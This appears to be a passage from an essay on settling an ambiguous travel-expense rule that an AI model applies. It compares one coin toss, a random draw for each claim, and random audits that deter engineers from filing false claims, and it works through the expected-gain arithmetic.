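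A lottery deserves this trust only if nobody can repeat it in secret. A finance director who tossed the coin alone could keep tossing until the director's preferred reading came up, so the engineers should be able to watch. The director and the engineers should also agree beforehand which reading each side of the coin stands for.

The usual objection to deciding legal questions by lot is that it treats like cases differently. If the assistant tosses a coin for each claim, two engineers with identical layovers may get different amounts. Dworkin's principle of integrity rules this out, even though both engineers had the same chance of the larger amount.

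A single draw avoids this problem because it chooses one rule for everyone. Neither reading has an advantage before the draw, and afterwards everyone with the same kind of layover gets the same reading. But the draw doesn't help engineers whose claims the assistant settled under the other reading before the company noticed the ambiguity, so the company may have to reopen those claims.

A critic could still object that people are entitled to reasons, and a coin toss isn't one. That objection is strong when the question has a right answer. If an old memo shows that the company meant layovers to count as travel, an engineer shouldn't lose her meal money because nobody looked for the memo. When the reasons are balanced, the company can at least explain why both readings were acceptable and why it used a lottery. Because declaring a tie is easier than studying the policy, someone should check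 that the reasons are balanced before the toss.

When courts assign judges at random, chance may determine who wins if two judges read a law differently. But each judge still has to give reasons, and a higher court can correct them. An assistant that picks a reading at random for each claim lacks both safeguards unless the company adds them.

Even so, a lottery is only one fair way to settle the matter. The company could let the engineers vote or, if it is willing to change the policy, choose a compromise such as paying half the meals and half the overtime. When nobody suspects bias, a deliberate choice by the finance department prevents switching as well as a lottery does and takes less effort.

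### Does unpredictability discourage manipulation?

Randomness might also help the company by making it harder for users to plan around a reading. Suppose an engineer knows that layovers count as travel, and orders $40 of extra food because the company will pay. If the assistant instead tosses a coin after she returns to decide whether they count, she will get back only $20 on average, so the extra food is less tempting.

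But the same uncertainty affects an engineer who only wants an ordinary dinner. She can't tell whether the company will pay for it, or whether she would do better to spend the evening answering email. The company discourages waste by making its policy less useful to everyone. It also has to stop people from asking again, since an unpredictable answer does little to deter waste if the engineer can request another one.

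Fixed randomization provides this kind of unpredictability only until the first decision becomes known. After that, engineers can plan around the reading as easily as if the company had written it into the policy. This helps honest engineers, but a company that wants to stay unpredictable to dishonest ones would do better to randomize something that honest people don't need to know in advance.

### Checking claims at random

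One such thing is which claims the company will check. Suppose an engineer can gain 10 units by inventing a client call during her layover. If the company catches her, she doesn't get the 10 units and loses another 40, perhaps through a fine or the loss of travel privileges. If the company checks a share q of claims and every check exposes a lie, her expected gain is

10(1 - q) - 40q = 10 - 50q.

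If 10 percent of claims are checked, she gains 5 units on average. At 20 percent she breaks even on average, and at any higher rate she loses. Checking at least one claim in five therefore removes the financial incentive to lie, if she cares only about her average gain.

More generally, the company needs to check at least g/(g + c) of claims, where g is the gain from an undetected false claim and c is the loss if the company catches it. If the penalty were 90 units, checking 10 percent of claims would be enough. If the company only refused the false claims it caught, c would be zero and it would have to check every claim. The required share also rises if checks are unreliable. If a check exposes a lie only half the time, the company has to check 40 percent of claims to get the same effect as perfect checks at 20 percent.

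Repeated attempts now raise the user's risk of getting caught. If the company checks a random 20 percent of claims, an engineer who files ten false ones has an 89 percent chance of getting caught at least once. A new random draw for each claim is therefore useful for choosing which claims to check, but harmful for choosing how to read the instruction.

The engineer must not be able to predict or escape the check. If the company checks every fifth claim, she can file a false one just after the company checks a colleague's. If she can withdraw a claim after learning it was selected, she risks nothing by lying. The company should select claims at random after engineers submit them, and complete each check even if the engineer withdraws the claim.

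Random checks also affect honest people less than random readings do. An honest engineer may have to find a receipt or name the client she called, but she gets the same payment whether or not the company checks her claim. But a 40-unit penalty would be harsh for an engineer who innocently misremembers the time of a call, and people might stop filing valid claims to avoid it. Someone should hear her explanation before the company imposes the penalty.

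Checking at random changes how closely the company examines a claim, but not how it reads the policy. It can't stop an engineer from using true claims to argue for whichever reading favors her each time. If she really bought an expensive dinner on one layover and worked for hours on the next, a checker will find both claims accurate. The checker could look for earlier requests in which she argued for the opposite reading, but switching readings would be a violation only if the company had already told its engineers to keep to one.
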